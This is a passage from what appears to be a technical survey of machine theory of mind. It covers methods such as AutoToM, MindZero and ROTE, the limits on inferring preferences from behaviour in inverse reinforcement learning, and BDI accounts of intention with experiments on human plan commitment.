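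*MuMA-ToM* (2024) points out that BIP-ALM also handles only one agent and relies on symbols its designers wrote by hand. The paper introduces a related method, LIMP, which represents everything in ordinary language and can infer whether one person is trying to help or hinder another. Researchers have tested both methods only on multiple-choice questions, according to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), whereas the host in the tea and coffee scene has no list of answers to choose from.

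Another follow-up, *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), used language models with up to 405 billion parameters to estimate the action probabilities. Larger models did better, especially when a small model with extra training guided them.

### Choosing which mental states to consider

BIP-ALM's designers decided in advance which mental states it would consider. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. A language model reads the question and proposes a minimal set of mental variables for answering it, using only the last time step. It then suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

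If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM tries adding another variable, such as the person's goal, and keeps the addition that helps most. If no addition helps enough, it includes an earlier time step and tries again. It compares the possible models by their utility,

U = −H − α|M|

where H is the entropy of the answer's probabilities, so it is high when the answer is uncertain. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is a small cost for each one.

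In one example, a florist, Kavya, sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts making a customer's bouquet with them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes what she observed and believed but not what she did, so it gives each answer a probability of 50%. The entropy H is then 0.693 and the complexity penalty is 0.04, so the utility U is −0.733, which is below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and her action. Her use of the roses is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

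This rule favors confident answers, which may be wrong. In the tea and coffee scene, H is 0.43 for the observer that assumed the agent knew about the tea and 0.66 for the one that allowed for doubt. If AutoToM started with a model that left out the agent's belief, it would pass the threshold from Kavya's example and stop without accounting for the possibility that the agent doubted there was any tea.

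AutoToM averaged 81% on five benchmarks with GPT-4o as its language model, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. When Zhang and colleagues specified the variables by hand, the average was 83%, so letting the program choose them lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. They acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable or misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

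Liao and colleagues found that this kind of system can also use evidence that the person never had. They added a record of what each character saw, heard and did, along with rules about which evidence bears on which mental state. With GPT-4o, the resulting system scored 95% on MMToM-QA, slightly higher than the people in the original study. They also ran a separate test based on 50 stories in which objects moved while a character wasn't looking. Without the record, the system always located the object correctly but identified the character's belief correctly only 22% of the time. With the record, it identified the belief correctly 99% of the time.

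*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a robot. A person and a robot build a structure out of coloured pieces, each knowing only how it should look from their own side. For every view the person might have been given, a language model predicts what they would do next. The robot compares these predictions with the person's actual moves to update its belief about their view. Pairs needed fewer steps with this system than with a version that left out the inference, but only five people took part.

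### Training a model to make the inference itself

AutoToM calls a language model many times for each question, which is too slow for a robot that has to help someone while they work. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to produce the answer in one pass. The model reads what a person has done so far and writes a list of possible mental states, m₁ to m_N, with a probability q for each. During training, a separate program gives the list a reward:

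R = Σ qᵢ [log P(a | mᵢ, s) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

P(a | mᵢ, s) is the probability of the person's actions so far if they had mental state mᵢ, and P(mᵢ) is how plausible that state was beforehand. The last term is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading probability across several possibilities. For each scene, the model writes 32 lists, and training makes it more likely to write lists like those with the highest rewards.

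The tea and coffee scene shows how the formula works. Suppose the agent walks to the coffee, and the model lists all four possible minds, which were equally plausible beforehand. The table gives the reward for three ways of assigning probabilities to these minds.

| | Tea lover, fairly sure of the tea | Tea lover, doubtful | Coffee lover, fairly sure of the tea | Coffee lover, doubtful | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
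| Probabilities from Bayes' rule | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.22 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.34 |
| Certainty about one mind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.39 |

The reward is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the best strategy would put all the probability on the doubtful coffee lover, who was only slightly more likely to take the coffee than two of the others.

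The formula doesn't use the person's true mental state, so MindZero can learn from records of behaviour alone, whereas ToMnet's belief head needed agents that reported their beliefs. But MindZero still needs a way to estimate how likely an action is given each mental state. A planner provided this estimate in the gridworld experiments. In the household experiments it came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, which also rated how plausible each goal was. MindZero therefore replaces labels with assumptions about how minds produce actions. If these are wrong, the trained model will make the same mistakes as a slower Bayesian observer based on the same assumptions.

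### Testing MindZero as a helper

In the main tests, a helper inferred a simulated person's goal while the person worked, and used this inference to decide how to help. The speed-up is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one, so a speed-up of 25% means the task takes four fifths as long with help.

| Model that infers the goal | Speed-up in gridworld | Speed-up in households |
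|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| The same size of model after MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Large Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

In the gridworld, the person wanted to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other. A slightly larger model with MindZero training reached 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were no help because they kept changing their predictions, so the helper kept changing direction. But MindZero's prompt included a hint, not given to the untrained models, that the person would pick up the nearer object first. The simulated person also planned by finding short paths, so a planner was well suited to judging the hypotheses during training.

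The household result is more informative, although MindZero's lead over Gemini 3 Flash was small and the test used only 16 episodes, each run three times. The small model also did better than Qwen3-235B, which had scored its hypotheses during training, so it must have learned to do more than copy the answers Qwen3-235B gives when asked directly.

Keeping several hypotheses open was important. When the small model could give only one hypothesis, the household speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3%. Without the entropy term, it fell to 5.2%. Removing the prior lowered it only to 17.0%, but without the prior the model can inflate its reward by proposing that the person wants every object in the apartment, which makes almost any action look likely.

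The training didn't work equally well for every model. Llama-3.2-3B's speed-up rose only from 2.3% to 4.3%. It couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on outputs from a larger Llama model. They think it learned the poor quality of those outputs along with the format. But on MMToM-QA, where it only had to choose between two answers, the same small model scored 78% after MindZero training, close to the 80% that AutoToM reached with Gemini 3 Flash.

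Twelve people also did four household tasks in the simulator. MindZero's average speed-up was 19.7%, compared with 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.6% for the untrained small model. Gemini's lead over MindZero was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are no longer the newest models from OpenAI and Google, so we can't tell from these results whether a small trained model can still keep up with the best large ones.

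### Modelling an agent as a short program

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that observers can often predict people's behaviour without inferring their beliefs and desires. For example, a driver can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, without knowing where the pedestrian is heading. Their method, ROTE, searches for a short computer program that would have produced the observed behaviour. Grace's rule that Harold goes to the last place he saw the food truck would be such a program.

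ROTE shows a language model the agent's recent observations and actions and asks for about 30 Python programs that could explain them. It then weighs the programs with Bayes' rule:

P(λ | h) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

Here λ is a program, h is the record of behaviour, and oᵢ is what the agent observed before taking action aᵢ. The prior P(λ) comes from the probability the language model gave to the program's text. Each program predicts one action at a time, but ROTE splits a small probability ε among the other actions in case the agent slips. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9 and each wrong one by 0.02. Two extra wrong predictions therefore make a program about 2,000 times less likely relative to another. ROTE replaces programs that fit badly, then predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the programs.

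Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two environments. In a gridworld with coloured blocks, it predicted up to ten moves ahead for agents that were either programs or people. In a household simulator, it predicted which of 19 tools an agent run by a language model would use next. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three small language models.

| Method | Scripted agents in the gridworld | People in the gridworld | Language-model agents in the household |
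|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Asking a language model directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings, and its programs worked better than the other methods when the same agent moved to a new grid. ROTE can be fast because, once it has found the programs, it can run them for many steps without calling the language model again.

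AutoToM's low scores are weak evidence against inferring beliefs and goals. In the gridworld, it did hardly better than guessing among the six actions, which would be right about 17% of the time. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero, which suggests that it wasn't working properly. MindZero reports that small models sometimes produce output that AutoToM can't read. A fairer test would run AutoToM on a larger model, such as GPT-4o, which the AutoToM paper used.

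The gridworld also suited ROTE. Jha and colleagues wrote the ten scripted agents as finite-state machines, programs that switch between a few internal states according to fixed rules. One agent walks left until it hits a wall, then right until it hits another. ROTE prompts the language model to write programs of the same general kind. ROTE didn't receive the scripts, but its assumption about how the agents worked was correct. Even the people in the gridworld were following descriptions of these ten scripts, so their behaviour was more regular than if they had chosen their own goals.

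Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the agents' moves. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from ROTE's, although they had seen three extra examples of each agent's behaviour. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive patterns, such as moving up and down, while people were better at predicting agents that patrolled the edge of the grid or had a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

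The household test is better evidence for ROTE because its agents followed no fixed script and did chores in a home they could only partly see. But ROTE only had to predict which tool an agent would use, such as one for picking something up, not which object the agent would use it on.

Jha and colleagues also compared open-ended programs with a stricter version of ROTE, which first describes the agent as a finite-state machine and then writes code to match. In the gridworld, the strict version did nearly as well as the open-ended one on scripted agents with their main language model. On people, strictness made little difference with that model but lowered accuracy from 31% to 25% with Llama 3.1. In the household, it lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% with the main model. Jha and colleagues take this as a sign that inverse planning may suit agents that pursue goals under uncertainty better than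 strict scripts do. But the evidence is mixed, because with Llama 3.1 the strict version scored 51% in the household and the open-ended one 44%, a difference within the margin of error.

ROTE predicts what an agent will do but doesn't separately estimate its beliefs or goals. Jha and colleagues suggest that if a belief is only a disposition to act in certain ways, inferring a program's internal states and the rules for moving between them amounts to inferring beliefs. They haven't yet tested whether the programs resemble the way people understand each other.

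## What behaviour cannot settle

An observer that is unsure about an agent can usually learn more by watching for longer. In the tea and coffee scene, doubtful tea lovers and doubtful coffee lovers both nearly always take the coffee. But the tea lovers walk to the far room about one time in twenty, and the coffee lovers about one time in five hundred, so an observer with a long enough record could tell them apart.

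Some minds, however, behave identically, and watching them for longer doesn't help distinguish them. A mental state is identifiable if unlimited behaviour of the kind observed would single it out. Behaviour can fail to do this because different rewards lead to the same choices, a strong desire offsets a weak belief, or a strange way of choosing offsets strange preferences.

### Different rewards, same choices

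Some differences between reward functions are harmless. If an agent gets an extra point whatever it does, or values everything twice as much, the same actions are still best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and consider it superficial.

Potential shaping causes more trouble. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

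R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves, so the changes to the reward cancel over a whole path. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that these changes leave the best policy the same.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads through a passage to tea, and the right door leads through another passage to coffee. The two explanations of its behaviour below leave out any penalty for walking and set γ to 1. We get the second from the first by giving the tea passage a potential of 8.

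| | Tea drinker | Door lover |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the left door | 0 | 8 |
| Drinking the tea | 10 | 2 |
| Opening the right door | 0 | 0 |
| Drinking the coffee | 4 | 4 |
| Total for going left | 10 | 10 |
| Total for going right | 4 | 4 |

With β at 0.5, both agents open the left door 95% of the time. If a builder swaps the passages so that the left door leads to the coffee, the tea drinker will usually go right, for 10 points instead of 4, while the door lover will usually still go left, for 12 points instead of 2. Their choices differ because the door lover gets the 8 points for opening the left door, wherever it leads. If the 8 points were for entering the tea passage, the two agents would still behave alike after the swap.

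Rawat and Rust describe the same risk for self-driving cars. If the inferred rewards mix up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, a car that uses them may drive well in the city but badly in the country. But some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. If the coffee became 3 points better, for example, the tea drinker and the door lover would change their choices by the same amount.

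Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when the agent follows the maximum-entropy version of the softmax rule. Even if the observer knows the policy π perfectly, it can choose any number v(s) as the long-run value of each state. The reward function

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

then produces exactly that policy. With 100 states and five actions, the observer has to find 500 rewards, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing 100 numbers are the values v(s). Setting them all to zero gives an agent that never looks ahead and simply enjoys whatever it usually does.

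The underlying difficulty is distinguishing what the agent enjoys now from what it expects to enjoy later. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward function up to a constant by watching two agents with the same rewards but either different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. In the door example, swapping the passages changes the environment, and changing the agent's patience would also work. If the agent counted the next step's rewards at half their value, the tea drinker would prefer the left door by 3 points and open it 82% of the time, while the door lover would prefer it by 7 points and open it 97% of the time.

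This result requires the observer to know both discount factors and how both environments work. The agents must also have the same rewards, which is easier to arrange with one person in two settings than with two people. If the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. When the agent has a fixed number of steps and its rewards stay the same throughout, its choices near the end depend less on what comes later. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which comparing early and late choices is enough, if the observer knows what the final state is worth.

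An observer that can choose the environments does even better. Amin and Singh describe an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Economists can rarely choose the environments they study, so they often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for leaving the market. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while its rewards and predictions are wrong.

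### A strong desire or a confident belief

Belief and desire can also make up for each other. In the tea and coffee scene, walking to the far room is worth

(probability of tea) × (worth of tea) − 5

to the agent. Only the product of the first two numbers affects its choice. The table compares two agents for whom coffee is worth 4, as before.

| | Tea worth 10, probability 0.4 | Tea worth 5, probability 0.8 |
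|---|---|---|
| Value of walking to the far room | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Value of walking to the coffee | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of taking the coffee | 82% | 82% |
| Value of the far room once the agent has seen the tea | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Probability of then walking to the far room | 82% | 27% |

While both agents remain unsure about the tea, they make the same choices. A Bayesian observer that starts by assigning the two minds equal probability will still do so after seeing coffee chosen a thousand times.

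As the last row shows, the host can tell the two agents apart by letting the agent see the tea. The agent may also find the tea without the host's help, since it walks to the far room 18% of the time. If the tea is always there, the agent's later choices will show how much it likes tea. The host could also measure the belief directly by offering a bet that pays a prize worth 5 if there is tea. The bet is worth 2 to the first agent and 4 to the second, however much either likes tea. The study of tennis players worked the same way, with winning as the prize.

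*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example in which an agent's belief determines whether its behaviour reveals a desire. The agent takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian cafe, perhaps because it set out for a noodle shop in the area without knowing the shop was closed. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the observer assumes the agent was confident the shop was open, but it reveals nothing about noodles if the observer assumes the agent thought the shop was closed.

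Uncertain agents are not always harder to understand. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and weigh one kind of mistake against another. It finds that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For instance, a doctor's choices in borderline cases reveal much more than those in obvious cases about whether the doctor worries more about missing a disease or about treating a healthy patient. The difficulty comes from not knowing what the agent believes. In the tea scene, an observer that knew the agent's probability of tea was 0.4 could work out from the agent's choices how much it valued tea.

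### Strange preferences or strange reasoning

Softmax rationality assumes that agents choose fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. The argument goes roughly like this:

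1. At best, the observer knows the person's whole policy, π = p(R). Every pair of planner and reward function that produces π fits this evidence equally well.
2. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. The usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. The complexity of a pair can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.
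4. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function generates the policy.
5. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a few extra lines of code turn the policy into one of them.
6. A sensible pair needs more information than the policy contains, such as which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. It is therefore probably more complex than the absurd pairs.
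7. Every sensible pair also has an opposite that is about equally simple. The person in the opposite pair wants the reverse and pursues it in the reverse way.
8. So a preference for simple explanations favours the absurd pairs over the sensible one, and can't tell the sensible one from its opposite.

The absurd pairs are easy to write down for a guest who always takes the coffee.

| Explanation | How the guest chooses | What the guest wants |
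|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever the guest in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Perfect minimiser | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever the guest in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 points for everything |

An agent that perfectly maximises a reward function and one that perfectly minimises the negative of that function act identically in every situation. A host who wants to please a guest needs to know which kind the guest is, because the minimiser dislikes every cup of coffee it takes and would be better off without any. Building new rooms or moving the tea wouldn't reveal the difference, because both agents would still make the same choices.

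The sixth step is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples instead of a proof. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's preferences would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, which suggests that the policy doesn't contain the answer.

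The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is the shortest possible program, so the argument assumes a language in which operations like adding a minus sign make a program only slightly longer. This mild assumption is enough for the seventh step, because even if a sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

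People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call such assumptions normative. An observer who asks the guest directly still has to assume that the answer is honest and well-informed. People's accounts of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

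### Assuming, modelling or learning the biases

Most researchers respond by assuming that agents are roughly rational, which in the softmax rule means making β positive. In the tea scene, changing the sign of β and of every reward and cost would leave all the probabilities the same, so the guest's behaviour cannot show that β is positive. The assumption is reasonable, but the designer has to supply it.

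Softmax rationality can also be too crude. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long things take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. Softmax rationality treats mistakes as random, so it gives no reason to prefer this explanation to one in which the student wanted to finish even later than they did.

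Evans and colleagues add known biases to the model. Their agents can have false beliefs and can discount future rewards hyperbolically, which means multiplying a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k at 1, such an agent prefers $100 today (worth 100) to $110 tomorrow (worth 55). But it prefers $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23), so on day 30 it will change its mind and prefer the $100. The observer infers k, the agent's preferences and beliefs, and whether the agent foresees its own changes of mind.

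In one example, an agent sets out for the vegetarian cafe but passes a doughnut shop and goes in there instead. An agent that foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid the shop. When an agent ended up with doughnuts two times out of three, the model that accounts for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour. Temptation got the highest ratings, but the participants had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe best.

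A probability of 0.59 is not much better than chance, and agreement with human judges shows only that the model shares their assumptions. Still, the model favoured the cafe more as the prior probability of very noisy choices decreased.

Knowing a person's bias can make their behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person would stay away whichever reward was larger, while an over-optimistic person would go for the larger one and so reveal which it was. But assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. If the observer took the late student for a hyperbolic discounter, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. In an exaggerated example from Shah and colleagues, a program trying to help then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

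Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent, then searched for the rewards that would make this network produce the agent's behaviour. Some agents gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping into a penalty area.

Even this method needs assumptions beyond the observed behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, but an agent that perfectly minimises its reward could also meet that condition. They therefore added the assumption either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its rewards in some of the tasks and can learn its biases there first.

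Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network's planning errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better. Better networks might reverse that result, but they would still need an assumption that rules out the minimiser.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

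Since no model of human choice is exactly right, it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0, where the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, which means they are practically unrelated.

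Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about the agent's discount factor or about what actions do, however slightly, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for perfectly rational agents and for the softmax and maximum-entropy models.

Such small errors can matter when large rewards almost cancel. Suppose an action loses 800 points now and gains 810 at the next step. It is worth 10 points to an agent that doesn't discount the future, 1.9 points to one with a discount factor of 0.99, and −6.2 points to one with a discount factor of 0.98. A reward function like this can explain an agent's behaviour under one discount factor and predict the opposite behaviour under a slightly different one.

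Drinks worth 10 and 4 are much less sensitive. The theorems concern the worst case, so one problematic pair of reward functions breaks the guarantee even if most pairs cause no trouble. An observer with good reasons to rule out huge rewards that nearly cancel may therefore do much better, but Skalse and Abate note that it must avoid also ruling out the true rewards.

For the softmax and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small error in the estimated policy can also lead to inferred rewards that are almost the opposite of the true ones. For example, if someone slightly prefers tea, a few unusual days can make it look like they slightly prefer coffee. That mistake hardly matters, but Skalse and Abate prove that the same thing can happen when the reward function as a whole is not small.

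Getting β wrong is comparatively harmless only when the observer infers every reward, because it then misjudges the scale of the rewards but still ranks the policies correctly. If some of the penalties are fixed, an error in β can reverse the inferred preference. In the tea scene, the designer fixes the penalty for a step at 1. In the earlier example of someone who took coffee on seven days out of ten, a β of 0.5 made tea worth 1.3 points more than coffee. With β at 0.25, the same choices imply that coffee is worth 0.4 points more than tea.

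### How each family deals with this

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer's assumptions settle most of these questions in advance. If the designer allows rewards to depend only on a road's type and speed limit, the observer can't attribute a route to a fondness for a particular junction. Standard methods also assume that the agent knows the facts, so they treat the agent's doubt about the tea as a weaker liking for tea.

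The food-truck model from Bayesian theory of mind allows even fewer reward functions, since only the trucks have value and every step carries a penalty. This leaves little room for potential shaping. The model considers different combinations of belief and desire and keeps all those that fit the behaviour. But when two combinations predict the same choices, their relative probabilities stay at the designer's prior. Modelling what the student could see helps, because what he does after looking into the parking space is new evidence. These inferences all depend on the planner, so a Bayesian observer with the wrong planner can be confidently wrong about both beliefs and desires.

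These problems don't affect networks that predict only actions as long as conditions stay the same. If two minds always behave identically in training, one prediction serves for both, and training gives ToMnet no signal to separate their embeddings. The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a network is trained on the choices of many agents who don't know whether the tea is there. Half value the tea at 10 and give it a probability of 0.4, and half value it at 5 and give it a probability of 0.8. If the host then shows an agent the tea, the network's best prediction from that agent's past choices is the average, a 54% chance of walking to the far room. The correct figure is 82% for agents who value the tea at 10 and 27% for the others. To do better, the network would need data on the same agent's choices when it knew the tea was there.

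Labels for mental states, like those used to train ToMnet's belief head, add information that behaviour lacks, but they don't let the network distinguish between two agents that behave identically. If three quarters of the training agents with a certain pattern of choices had a tea value of 10 and a probability of 0.4, the network will learn to assign 75% probability to that combination whenever it sees the pattern. This estimate is sensible only for populations with a similar mix of agents. When the labels come from human judges, the network also learns the judges' assumptions about what people want and how rational they are.

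Language models get such assumptions from text, in which people constantly explain each other's behaviour. A model trained on these explanations is unlikely to generate the hypothesis that a guest who drinks coffee hates it and reliably chooses what he hates. This makes the model useful for generating hypotheses, but its preference for sensible explanations comes from the people who wrote the text, and the guest's behaviour can't confirm it.

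## Intention as commitment, and how symbolic recognition compares with learning

The explanations of behaviour so far have combined what an agent wants, what it believes and how it chooses. They left out any plan the agent had already made, like Nadia's plan to take the number 4 bus to the pool after work. This omission matters if having a plan changes what people do, but not if they weigh up their desires afresh at every step.

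### Why an intention is not just a strong desire

Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans change what people do. Nadia may want both to swim and to see a film at seven, but she can't sensibly intend both, so intending to swim rules out planning to see the film. It also stops her weighing the two and gives her new problems to solve, such as when to pack her bag and which bus to catch. Merely wanting to see the film gives her no reason to look up when it starts.

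To carry out an intention, an agent must also bring about the outcome in the way it intended. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, retell a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Tom wants to poison his uncle. On the way to buy the poison, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Tom has what he desired, but he hasn't carried out his intention.

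Bratman argues that people have intentions partly because thinking is slow. A person who settles on a plan can rely on earlier thinking instead of starting again. Plans also make people predictable, both to others and to themselves. Malle and Knobe (2001) proposed that people distinguish intentions from desires in much the same way in everyday life, by what they are about, what part they play in reasoning and how committed the person is.

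### Intention in logic

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned part of this account into logic in 1990. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque build intention out of beliefs and goals. The main building block is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if

P-GOAL(p) = GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(not p) ∧ [GOAL(later p) lasts until BEL(p) or BEL(never p)]

The agent wants p to become true, believes that p isn't true yet, and keeps the goal at least until it believes that p is true or never will be. A looser version also lets the agent drop the goal when it believes the reason for it no longer holds. If Nadia is going to the pool only because a friend asked her, she may drop the goal when she learns that the friend has cancelled.

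To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of doing it just after believing that one is about to do it. The belief condition rules out Tom's case, because he had no idea that he was about to kill his uncle.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, instead of defining it in terms of the other two. Their logic adds rules that connect the three. For example, an agent can have only goals that it believes it has some way of achieving, and can intend only what is among its goals. They also describe three degrees of commitment.

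| Commitment | The agent keeps an intention until | If Nadia hears that the pool is shut | If Nadia no longer wants to swim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | She sets off anyway | She sets off anyway |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed | She drops the plan | She sets off anyway |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | She drops the plan | She drops the plan |

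Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal corresponds to single-minded commitment.

### How a BDI agent reasons

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connect the logic to working software. A BDI agent repeats a cycle:

1. It looks at new events and lists the options they raise.
2. It deliberates and selects some of these options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next step of an intention.
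5. It takes in any new events from outside.
6. It drops the goals and intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible.

A programmer usually gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan lists the event that triggers it, the beliefs under which it applies and a series of steps. Some steps are themselves goals, and the agent chooses how to achieve them only when it reaches them. An agent with Nadia's plan could commit to the step "get to the pool" in the morning and decide between the bus and a taxi at five o'clock.

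Four questions for the methods that infer minds follow from this:

- **Commitment:** does the agent in the observer's model stick to a goal when another becomes slightly better?
- **Partial plans:** can that agent settle on a plan and leave the details for later?
- **Reconsideration:** does it drop a goal for the right reasons, such as finding that the goal is impossible?
- **Consistency with belief:** does it intend only what it believes it can do, and avoid intending two things that it believes can't both happen?

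### Pushed off course

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people show commitment without being asked to. Fifty students were each told to move a hungry character across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally good and equally far away. The students knew that each step had a 10% chance of making the character drift into a neighbouring square.

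In the tenth and last trial, the drift was planned rather than random. As soon as a student moved the character closer to one restaurant and further from the other, the program pushed it the opposite way, leaving the other restaurant two steps nearer than the one the student had chosen. None of the students suspected that the push was deliberate.

An agent that only maximises reward should switch to the nearer restaurant, and a simulated MDP agent did so in all 50 runs. Of the 50 students, 35 carried on to their original restaurant. The other 15 may have made a mistake, lost their resolve or sensibly changed their minds. In a second experiment with 20 students, the push left the two restaurants equally far away, and 19 students carried on to their first choice, compared with 11 of 20 simulated agents.

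An observer that infers only rewards would misread this behaviour. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point and β is 0.5, as in the tea and coffee scene. For 70% of people to choose a restaurant two steps further away, its reward would have to be about 3.7 points higher than the other's. The observer would therefore conclude that these people strongly prefer the restaurant they set out for, although the two are equally good. It would then expect them to choose that restaurant again from a new starting point, even if it were three steps further away.

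Two other results are harder to explain as mere reluctance to change course. In some mazes with two restaurants, people came to a crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and another, equally short, kept both within reach. An MDP agent assigns both paths the same value. People who had already taken four steps chose the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time, as though they were removing the temptation to switch. In an online replication the figure was 64%, but it fell to 34% when the crossroads came at the start, before people had time to make up their minds. The preference disappeared when Cheng and colleagues moved the restaurants so that either path kept both within reach.

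In the third game, people ate dots. There were always two on the screen, and a new one replaced each dot they ate. People chose the old dot 17% of the time when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was five steps further away than the old one. They seem to have already planned to eat the old dot next when the new one appeared.

Planning a route across an empty grid takes little effort, so the effort saved by not replanning seems too small to explain why people stuck to their plans. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people also act so that an imagined onlooker could tell what they are doing. In a follow-up study, people stuck to their goals more when someone was watching. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiments were not designed to test this idea, but people's paths were easier to read than those of the simulated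 agents. A Bayesian observer that assumed one fixed goal identified people's destinations several steps earlier.

### The four families on the checklist

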